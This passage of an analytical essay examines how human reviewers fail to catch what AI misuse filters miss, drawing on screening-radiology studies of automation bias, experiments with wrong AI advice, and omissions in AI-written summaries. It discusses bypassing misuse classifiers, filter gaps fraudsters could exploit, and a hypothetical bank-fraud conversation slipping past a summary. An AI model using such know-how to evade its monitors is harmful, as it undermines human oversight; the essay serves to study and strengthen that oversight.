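After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both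 harmless and harmful uses.

People therefore read 92 transcripts. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading ordinary contractor conversations that Sonnet 5 had passed. By that account, the retrospective review had the same weakness as a queue with no sampling, and its reassuring result depends on how many harmful conversations the model missed.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would have put only a loose limit on how many harmful ones the scan missed. If staff had read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, they could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one in 1,000, which would still allow for 133,000 harmful exchanges. The red-teaming conversations offer a better test, because many of them should contain the kind of content that the scan was looking for. The 378 flagged ones show that Sonnet 5 could recognise some of it. To estimate its miss rate,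 Anthropic would also need to count the harmful red-teaming conversations that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

Anthropic has other reasons to think the gap did little damage, including that most of the conversations were short. But it also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry, and suspects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers have often bypassed them rather than found wording that gets through. A risk estimate based only on the classifiers' and reviewers' miss rates would omit that possibility.

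### When a missing flag reassures the reader

Even reviewers who see every case may take the absence of a flag as a sign that a case is safe. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, measured how much this might matter in breast screening. They studied ImageChecker, a tool that marks possibly abnormal areas of a mammogram. An earlier evaluation had found that it marked around 90% of cancers, but it also placed an average of two marks per case.

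In an earlier trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the tool, and the tool made no significant difference to their average accuracy. But it missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show what readers did when it failed. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers chosen so that the tool had missed 20 of them. It had put no marks on nine of those 20 and had marked only the wrong places on the other eleven.

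Twenty readers from the trial examined the new cases with the tool's marks. The researchers again told them to look at the films normally first, but didn't tell them that the tool would miss far more cancers this time. The readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial. To find out whether the tool had misled them or the cases were hard, the researchers showed the same cases without the marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

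| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |
| Normal, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |

The unaided readers never saw the tool's marks, so their results show the effect of cancers being hard for both people and the tool to detect. They missed 43% of the 20 cancers that the tool had missed, but only 10% of those it had marked correctly. Readers with the tool missed 61% and 19%, respectively. Their rates give a coherence index of 0.42, and the unaided readers' rates give 0.33, so most of the apparent dependence could come from hard cases.

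Comparing the two groups on the same cancers should show the tool's influence. On the 20 cancers that the tool missed, the miss rate was 18 percentage points higher for readers who saw its output than for those who didn't. On the nine with no marks, the difference was 25 points.

Some of that difference may have another cause. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study after seeing the results of the first. The group with the tool also did 9 points worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. This gap was not statistically significant, but it might mean that these readers were less skilled or less inclined to recall anyone. Subtracting it from the 25-point gap leaves 16 points. Adjusting the odds of a correct decision instead, which is reasonable when the percentages differ this much, leaves about 8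 points on the unmarked cancers and no harm from misplaced marks. Both adjustments are rough because they rely on only ten correctly marked cancers.

Readers with the tool recalled fewer women in every row of the table, whether or not the women had cancer. A general reluctance to recall patients in that group could explain this pattern. Reassurance from unmarked images could also explain it, at least in the rows without marks, where readers with the tool cleared more of both the normal cases and the cancers. Both differences in those rows were statistically significant.

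Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six senior readers re-examined all 30, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Four of those were among the nine unmarked cancers. With those six cancers excluded, readers caught 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it. The difference remained highly significant, but it was based on only five cancers.

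Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. The reader might search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. Or the reader might notice something ambiguous, see that the tool had not marked it, and decide it was harmless. Telling readers to search more carefully would not help those who had found the cancer and dismissed it.

The readers also had little idea how badly the tool was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. Their trust came from a period when the tool had worked well. The experiment created this sudden, unannounced decline artificially, but a misuse filter could easily decline in the same way if fraudsters found a new wording it did not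 recognise.

### The same readers with and without the tool

The original trial avoids the problem of mismatched groups, because every reader saw every case both with and without the tool. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data to see whether gains and losses had cancelled out to give the average result of no effect. Using the readings made without the tool, they rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's skill by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases wrongly recalled.

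With the tool, the 44 weaker readers' detection rate on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 32 more cancers caught in nearly 2,000 readings. The six strongest readers' rate on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points with it, or roughly 13 fewer caught in about 90 readings. Without the tool, the strongest readers had caught 40% of the difficult cancers and the others 29%, so a fall of 14.5 points would eliminate that advantage.

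The tool was weak on the same cases, correctly marking 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Another count in the paper puts the total marked correctly at 45 rather than 41. Such a weakness would be a problem for a company that relies on its best reviewers to catch what a filter misses, because the tool would be least reliable on the cases that most need their skill.

But the finding for the strongest readers is fragile. The researchers decided where to divide strong readers from weak ones, and easy cancers from difficult ones, after seeing where the effects appeared. Readers chosen for an unusually good performance also tend to do less well the next time, with or without a tool. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this affected their results much, because the readers' skill ratings did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they caught. That is only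 partly reassuring, because the ratings came from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. When the researchers analysed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, they found no significant effect in either group. The reanalysis gives stronger support to the claim that an average can hide opposite effects than to the claim that missing marks caused these losses.

Newer AI can also make readers recall fewer women. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them with cancer, and settled doubtful cases by discussion. They caught 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed, but they also cleared 71 more of the 379 women without cancer. The unusual mix of cases probably explains part of this shift. In the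 original screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women, so the test setting seems to have made readers much more willing to recall women. The AI, which matched radiologists' performance in ordinary screening, may have moved them back towards their usual habits. The readers did miss more cancers with AI in the experiment, but this does not show that AI would reduce detection in everyday screening.

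### AI-supported screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial found a benefit from AI in everyday screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The share of cancers missed was therefore about a quarter lower with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, known as interval cancers, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

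*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so more false alarms did not account for the higher detection rate.

Under standard double reading, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. In the Swedish trial, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations that the AI scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support, so the trial combined sorting examinations by risk with highlighting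 suspicious findings, two uses that *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* lists separately. In interim results, reading workload fell by 44%.

This is much safer than a queue that hides unflagged cases, because a radiologist read every examination. But a cancer with a low score was read by only one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist was using the same AI that had scored it too low. We can't tell from the overall detection rate how often radiologists missed such cancers. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gave high scores to 80 of every 100 cancers and low scores to the other 20. Radiologists might have missed 5% of the high-scoring cancers and 77.5% of the low-scoring ones, or they might have missed 18% and 25.5%. Both combinations give the trial's overall miss rate of 19.5%, but the miss rate for low-scoring cancers is about three times as high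 in the first as in the second.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running the AI on the mammograms of women in the standard group and comparing how often each group's radiologists missed cancers that the AI scored low. The misses in the standard group would show how often radiologists and the AI have difficulty with the same cancers. Any additional misses in the AI group would show the combined effect of the AI's influence and the lack of a second reader.

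Past screening records suggest a large overlap between the cancers that AI and radiologists find difficult. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI system to past examinations of 1,254 women with breast cancer. The AI gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening but only 40.0% of the interval cancers. By the same counts, radiologists had missed 12% of the cancers with the top score and 73% of the 252 with lower scores. The AI scored the examinations afterwards, so it could not have influenced the radiologists' decisions. The 73% probably overstates the problem, because some interval cancers would not have been visible at screening.

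The overlap is far from complete, though. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* analysed 249,402 Danish screenings, comparing an AI working alone with the first radiologist to read each mammogram. When set to the same specificity as the first readers, the AI picked out 117 interval cancers, while the first readers picked out 39. The AI found fewer of the screen-detected cancers, 1,156 compared with 1,252. The comparison on interval cancers favours the AI, because a cancer counts as an interval cancer only if the radiologists' screening process missed it. Even so, the AI caught some cancers that people had overlooked.

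Another Swedish-style arrangement would let the AI add cases for review without reassuring the reviewers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so a low risk score could not make them less careful. A high enough score sent the examination to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it.

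## Recommendations that the reviewer follows when they are wrong

When a reviewer opens a case, the review tool often shows its own answer, such as "no violation", a suggested diagnosis or a risk score. In the earlier example, reviewers who saw the filter's answer missed 70% of the cases the filter had missed. That figure was hypothetical, but several research teams have measured real rates by showing people wrong recommendations and counting how often people followed them.

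### How a displayed verdict changes a decision

Suppose a reviewer opens the conversation about the pensioner letters and, before reading any of it, sees "no violation, 92% confidence" at the top of the screen. People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, especially if it is plausible. Psychologists call this anchoring. The reviewer might otherwise have asked what the user was trying to do, but now she is more likely to ask whether "no violation" fairly describes some polite letters from a bank, and it seems to.

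The verdict can also shorten her search. The first few messages fit it, so she may stop before she reaches the telephone script, or skim the script without connecting it to the earlier list of customers' worries. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers that gives some evidence that AI prompts affect search. The prompts changed where the readers looked only when they were wrong.

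Even if she reads everything and notices the pattern, she may doubt herself. The tool has been right all week, so she could decide that she is reading too much into ordinary letters, and the company would then miss a problem she had already noticed.

Most experiments record only the final answer, so they show how often people follow wrong advice, but not whether they do so because of anchoring, a shorter search or self-doubt.

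### When deferring makes sense

Following a tool that is usually right is often sensible. Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a reviewer on 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26 cases on average, and the tool will be right about 18 of those. If the reviewer always follows the tool, she will be right on 90 cases instead of 80. She will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, but that does not show she was careless.

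The same habit fails when her job is to catch what a filter misses. In the earlier pool of a million conversations, 100 were harmful. A tool that repeats the filter's "no violation" for every conversation is right 99.99% of the time, but a reviewer who always agrees with it catches none of the 100.

Her own suspicions will look unreliable by comparison. Suppose that, working alone, she would suspect 80 of the 100 harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 80 correct suspicions and 9,999 false ones, so she is right in fewer than 1% of her disagreements with the tool, and she will learn to give in. Pursuing every suspicion is still worthwhile if missing a harmful conversation is at least 125 times as bad as checking a harmless one, which is plausible for a serious fraud but not for mild rudeness.

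A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer uses a tool. A better measure is how often she rejects its advice when it is wrong, compared with when it is right.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that includes how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers were simulating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

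| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms. The table does not show how many of these errors the suggestions caused, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading. Right suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, and the 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest. A wrong rating is also not always a missed cancer, since a radiologist can rate a healthy breast as too suspicious.

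The review also points out that AI systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. It treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of the effect in routine screening. The artificial error rate could overstate or understate that effect, because radiologists using a more accurate tool would see fewer wrong suggestions but might trust each one more.

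In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a label on each X-ray showed a supposed AI result of "normal" or "abnormal", which an experimenter also read aloud. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the labels wrong, marking four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. They excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the study.

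| Condition | Misses on the four cancers labelled normal | False alarms on the eight healthy patients labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result stays in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |

The same radiologists had found nearly all of these cancers without AI, so hard-to-see cancers cannot explain the increase. This result is easier to interpret than those of the earlier mammography studies, which did not separate the difficulty of the cancers from the influence of the AI. The rise in the miss rate from 2.7% to 33.0% falls between moderate and high dependence on Swain and Guttmann's scale. An analyst who assumed that these radiologists and the AI failed independently would have underestimated their joint misses by a factor of 12. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because five radiologists and four cancers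 give only 20 readings per session. The confidence interval for the unaided miss rate extends up to 16%.

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether radiologists would be more reluctant to contradict an AI if its answer stayed on file. Keeping the result rather than deleting it made no statistically significant difference to misses. It made a significant difference to false alarms, but only of 5.5 percentage points. Fear of a record may therefore make radiologists slightly more likely to agree with the AI, but it explains little of why they follow wrong answers, since misses were still about ten times the unaided rate when they expected the result to be deleted. Real legal liability might have a larger effect than the experiment could show.

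*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller losses. In the study, 94 student and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, each judged three examinations from a set of 21 covering the arm, hand and shoulder region. They first answered without help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its verdict with a confidence percentage. The study used a real AI that performed poorly, getting only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

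Reviewers' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points, from 49.2% to 62.6%, on examinations the AI got right, and fell by 4.8 points, from 62.3% to 57.5%, on those it got wrong. On the examinations the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Only the gain was statistically significant.

The losses may have been small partly because participants had already examined the images and answered before they saw the AI's output, so it could make them doubt their answer but could not shorten their first look. Their average trust in the AI fell from about 4 out of 5 to about 3.3, so they may also have noticed that it was poor. Its confidence percentages were not a reliable sign of when it was wrong. In one examination with an abnormality, it reported 99.3% confidence that there was none.

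If people reacted to other tools in the same way, any tool that was right more than about 26% of the time would raise their average accuracy. But on the cases a filter missed, a tool that repeats the filter's verdict is always wrong, so it only lowers the reviewer's accuracy.

### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent, confident prose, which might make people more likely to accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. It does describe a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. The course did not prevent the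 harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial could not show this because it included no untrained physicians.

In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. So a company would probably gain little by having a colleague, instead of a tool, pass the filter's verdict to the reviewer.

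People also reject good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of language models would make them reject good advice more often.

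How a tool presents its advice can make a large difference. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied 450 members of the public in Germany, not trained moderators, who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. Each saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which law an illegal post broke. One group saw a single suggested law, already highlighted, with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI. In the two AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

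| Form of advice | Correct law chosen when the AI was right | Correct law chosen when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One highlighted suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The two illegal posts were variants of the same case, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the 41-point drop with a single suggestion. With arguments for and against, the drop was only 8 points, even though the researchers had given the wrong law stronger supporting arguments. On these figures, a single suggestion gives higher average accuracy only if the tool is right more than about 86% of the time. Decisions were also quicker with a single suggestion, taking a median of 204 seconds compared with 236.

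People were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when it was plausible. For a post that incited hatred, for example, they were more likely to accept "incitement to crime" than an unrelated law. Developers can probably remove absurd mistakes more easily than subtle ones, so a good tool's remaining errors could be hard to catch. However, the experiment only tested how people classify illegal posts, not whether the AI could persuade them that an illegal post was harmless.

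Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. In the debt-collection cases they studied, Los Angeles court staff must first check that the creditor's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements, with about four minutes for each case. The researchers built an assistant that judges whether a case meets each requirement and links its answer to passages in the court papers. They had 66 law students review 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without.

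Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They also caught more of the defects.

| Type of defect | Number of defects | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should reduce the amount owed | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Needs corrected papers | 44 | 86% | 89% |

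Most of this gain comes from the middle row, where students with the assistant caught six more defects. The other two rows differ by one defect each. Some of the unaided students' misses may also have come from the ten-minute limit, since the website marked any requirement they had not reached by then as satisfied.

Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but unaided students tended to do slightly better on those items, so some of its errors carried over into the aided students' answers. This harm was small compared with the benefit on other items. On six of the seven requirements in the study, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone.

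The task probably helped, because a student can check a payment date or an address in seconds by looking at the cited page. But no single passage settles whether the pensioner letters are fraudulent, so a reviewer would have to repeat most of the work to check that verdict. The court assistant was also not repeating an earlier filter's verdict.

### Whether shared advice makes reviewers err alike

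Under the beta model, a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see the same misleading verdict. Several studies have tested whether shared advice makes people's answers or errors more alike.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that shared suggestions can make people's answers much more alike. In the preregistered experiment, 410 annotators labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations. In the main part, on COVID-19 and vaccination, five people labelled each of 200 quotations. Without suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The share that all five applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

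The suggestions also made the model look more accurate. Researchers often score a model by its F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of correct labels the model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when measured against unaided annotators and 0.79 when measured against annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. A company could be misled in the same way if it tested a filter against decisions from reviewers who had seen the filter's output. It would underestimate the filter's miss rate, and the reviewers' close agreement with one another would look like a sign of quality.

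More agreement does not necessarily mean more error. The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, and the suggestions may have helped annotators notice some that unaided annotators had overlooked. One label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19, and no answer key existed to check which number was more accurate.

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI errors had passed into human forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. Three models from different companies tended to be wrong about the same questions, with an average error correlation of 0.77. If many forecasters had consulted such models, the crowd's predictions should have moved towards the models' answers, including the wrong ones.

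Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but mainly because it was moving towards the eventual outcome. After adjusting for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved about 0.2 points closer to the models for every 10 percentage points between them. The confidence interval ran from about −0.3 to 0.7 points, so the estimate was not statistically different from zero.

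This is weak evidence that AI errors do not spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It used the first crowd forecast after 1 February 2023, when few people had had time to change their habits. It compared that forecast with those of later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy them. Spiro could not observe who had used AI.

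The forecasting data also suggest that people and models can share errors even when neither has advised the other. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few for a firm conclusion, but models learn from human writing and could easily pick up human biases from it.

AI help made people's errors less alike in cancer diagnosis. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to judge whether each of 30 lung scans showed cancer, and half of them did. The AI was right on 25 scans. Trainees who had its help during the task were right 75.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who never had it.

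Each group had 84 trainees. When an unaided trainee misjudged a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 had misjudged it too. With AI help, the average was 26. Some of that drop is expected, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer to share. If the same number of mistakes had been spread at random over the scans, the averages would have been about 27 without AI help and 20 with it. The overlap beyond chance shrank from about 20 people to about 5.

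He and colleagues also simulated committees of three trainees who decided by majority vote. Unaided committees were 5.1 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their members had erred independently. With AI help, the shortfall was 2.3 points. Unaided trainees probably misread many of the same difficult scans, and the AI corrected some of those shared mistakes. The trainees also followed the AI selectively, agreeing with it 77% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong.

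Some trainees saw the AI's output only during a 25-minute training session and then worked without it. They became more accurate than trainees who had never used it, but their committees fell 6.4 points short of independence, slightly more than the unaided committees did. Learning from the same AI may have left them with some of the same blind spots.

These results are less reassuring for a safeguard than the gain in overall accuracy suggests. Trainees who had AI help only during the task missed about 29% of the cancers, compared with 21% for unaided trainees. Their overall accuracy improved because their false alarms on healthy patients fell by more than their misses rose, from about 43% to 20%. Trainees who had the AI in both training and the task did not miss significantly more cancers than the unaided group.

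An average over all cases can also hide what happens on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose two reviewers each examine 1,000 harmful cases, and a tool misses 100 of them. Another 200 are hard for people but easy for the tool. The rates below are invented, and the reviewers err independently within each row.

| Type of harmful case | Number | Each reviewer misses, unaided | Each reviewer misses, with the tool | Both miss, unaided | Both miss, with the tool |
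|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, tool right | 700 | 5% | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Hard, tool right | 200 | 80% | 10% | 128 | 2 |
| Tool misses | 100 | 20% | 70% | 4 | 49 |
| All | 1,000 | 21.5% | 12.5% | 134 | 53 |

The tool helps by every overall measure. Each reviewer misses fewer cases, and the correlation between the reviewers' errors falls from 0.52 to 0.34. But among the 100 cases that the tool misses, the number that both reviewers miss rises from 4 to 49. If the tool is repeating the verdict of a filter that blocks everything it flags, those 49 cases get past the filter and both reviewers.

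It is unclear whether the lung-scan experiment followed this pattern. Trainees with AI help erred on 33% of their judgments of the five scans that the AI got wrong, compared with 23% on the other 25, but those five scans may have been harder. The unaided trainees' error rate on the same five scans would show whether the AI had caused more errors, and counting shared errors on those scans alone would show whether it had caused trainees to make the same ones.

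## Summaries, explanations and approval requests written by AI

In the experiments on wrong recommendations, people could examine the X-ray, the post or the court papers. A reviewer who works from an AI-written summary may never see the case itself. If the model does not classify a detail as important, the summary omits it, and the reviewer cannot recover it by reading the summary more carefully.

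### A true summary and a wrong decision

Suppose the conversation about the pensioner letters runs to 60 messages. At message 41, the user asks for one more line in the telephone script, for customers who say they would rather hang up and ring the number on their bank card. The line should persuade them to stay on the call. Banks tell customers to hang up and ring that number, so this request is the clearest sign of fraud in the conversation. But the model treats it as another small edit and writes this summary:

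"The user drafted a security letter for a bank's customers, simplified it for older readers and turned it into a telephone script. The tone is polite. The user did not ask for anyone's account details."

Every statement in the summary is true. The reviewer reads it carefully, compares it with the company's fraud policy and clears the case. If 499 of every 500 conversations that fit this summary are harmless, her decision is reasonable on the evidence she has. Message 41 would change her mind, but nothing in the summary gives her a reason to look for it. The filter has already passed the conversation, so the case becomes a joint miss.

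Omissions in an AI summary are harder to detect than false statements, which at least give a reviewer something to check. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain why in *OmitEHR*, a study of AI summaries of hospital records. To find an omission, a checker has to go through the whole record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

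The effect on the conditional miss rate depends on how often reviewers go back to the original. Among the harmful cases that the filter missed, let a be the share whose summary omits the decisive detail, and r the share of those in which the reviewer reads the original anyway. Let h be the reviewer's miss rate when she does see the detail. If she always clears a case when she sees only the incomplete summary, then:

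conditional miss rate = a × (1 − r) + [1 − a × (1 − r)] × h

The beta equation applies here too, with β = a × (1 − r), where r is the share of originals that reviewers open. If a is 50%, r is 20% and h is 20%, the conditional miss rate is 52%. Training that halved h would lower it only to 46%, while getting reviewers to open 60% of the originals would lower it to 36%. Getting them to open that many may be hard, because reviewers tend to open the original when something looks odd, and these summaries leave out the odd part.

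Summaries can still be worth having. A reviewer with two minutes to read 60 messages might miss message 41 more than half the time, so a summary that mentioned it half the time could improve on her unaided reading.

### How much AI summaries omit

Much of the evidence on omissions comes from hospitals. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians who tried a summarising tool on recent patient records. The physicians' comments on 147 summaries included 46 reports of missing information and only five of false statements. One summary omitted a patient's kidney transplant assessment, which was in a note the tool had summarised. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only short inputs, so newer models may omit less. But the physicians could report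 only the omissions they noticed, so 46 is probably an undercount.

Lin and colleagues looked for omissions in summaries by a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained a detector on older summaries written by clinicians to learn which facts clinicians usually include. For each of 25 hospital stays, two clinicians checked the detector's ten strongest candidates without knowing which method had found them. They confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. That count generously includes omissions that only one clinician confirmed, but the limit of ten candidates may have excluded others. When the researchers instead had a language model judge which facts mattered, the clinicians confirmed only 3.3 omissions per summary. A second model asked to check a company's summaries for gaps will therefore probably miss some.

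*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that 20 of the AI summaries at a Dutch hospital (6.8%) scored at most 2 out of 5 for completeness. Ten of them lacked the clinical course, and nine lacked the management plan. A physician would probably notice a missing section, but a single missing test result is much harder to spot.

Replacing an AI summary with a colleague's would not guarantee a complete account, because people leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries of simulated patient records above those by other clinicians in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI had not omitted important information.

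Telling readers to verify what the AI wrote would not be enough either. Clinicians in the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had come across errors checked more. Some may have sensibly focused on the passages most likely to be wrong. But even someone who checks every line will mainly catch false statements, because facts the AI omitted do not appear in the draft.

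### Whether the omissions change decisions

Two 2026 studies measured the effect of lost information on decisions, though both used AI models in place of human readers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had two models read 300 company filings and judge whether each supported a negative, neutral or positive view of the company. The models then judged the same companies from AI summaries about 4% as long as the filings. Their decisions changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when they reread the full filing.

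The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a decision, the original decision returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it in only 16% to 19%. An instruction to preserve context lowered the rate of changed decisions from 31.5% to 21.2%. Lee and colleagues compared the changed decisions with the models' own readings of the full filings, not with how the companies later performed, so the changed decisions were not necessarily worse.

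*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found much less harm. It tested replies that language models had shortened to suit a user's stored preferences. A capable model played the user, read each reply and made a plan. Its plans were harmful 20% of the time in the baseline condition and 20% to 23% in the others, apparently because the model used its own knowledge to fill gaps in the replies. The study left open whether people would do as well. In misuse review, general knowledge would help much less, because a reviewer cannot use it to work out what a particular user typed in a particular message.

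The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which human decision-makers used AI summaries of asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Staff who had the summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on average reviewing a transcript, and checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without them.

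However, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot study could not show what staff would do with a bad one. None of the staff interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but that is weak evidence because people can misjudge how they use automation, as the pilots in the false engine-fire test did.

The asylum summaries did not show where in the transcript each piece of information came from, and some staff said this limited the time they saved. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a UK immigration-law website, argues that the Home Office's tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" when they could have indexed or organised the existing material. An index can also lead a decision-maker to miss an important passage, but they would still be judging the applicant's own words.

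### Explanations and sources

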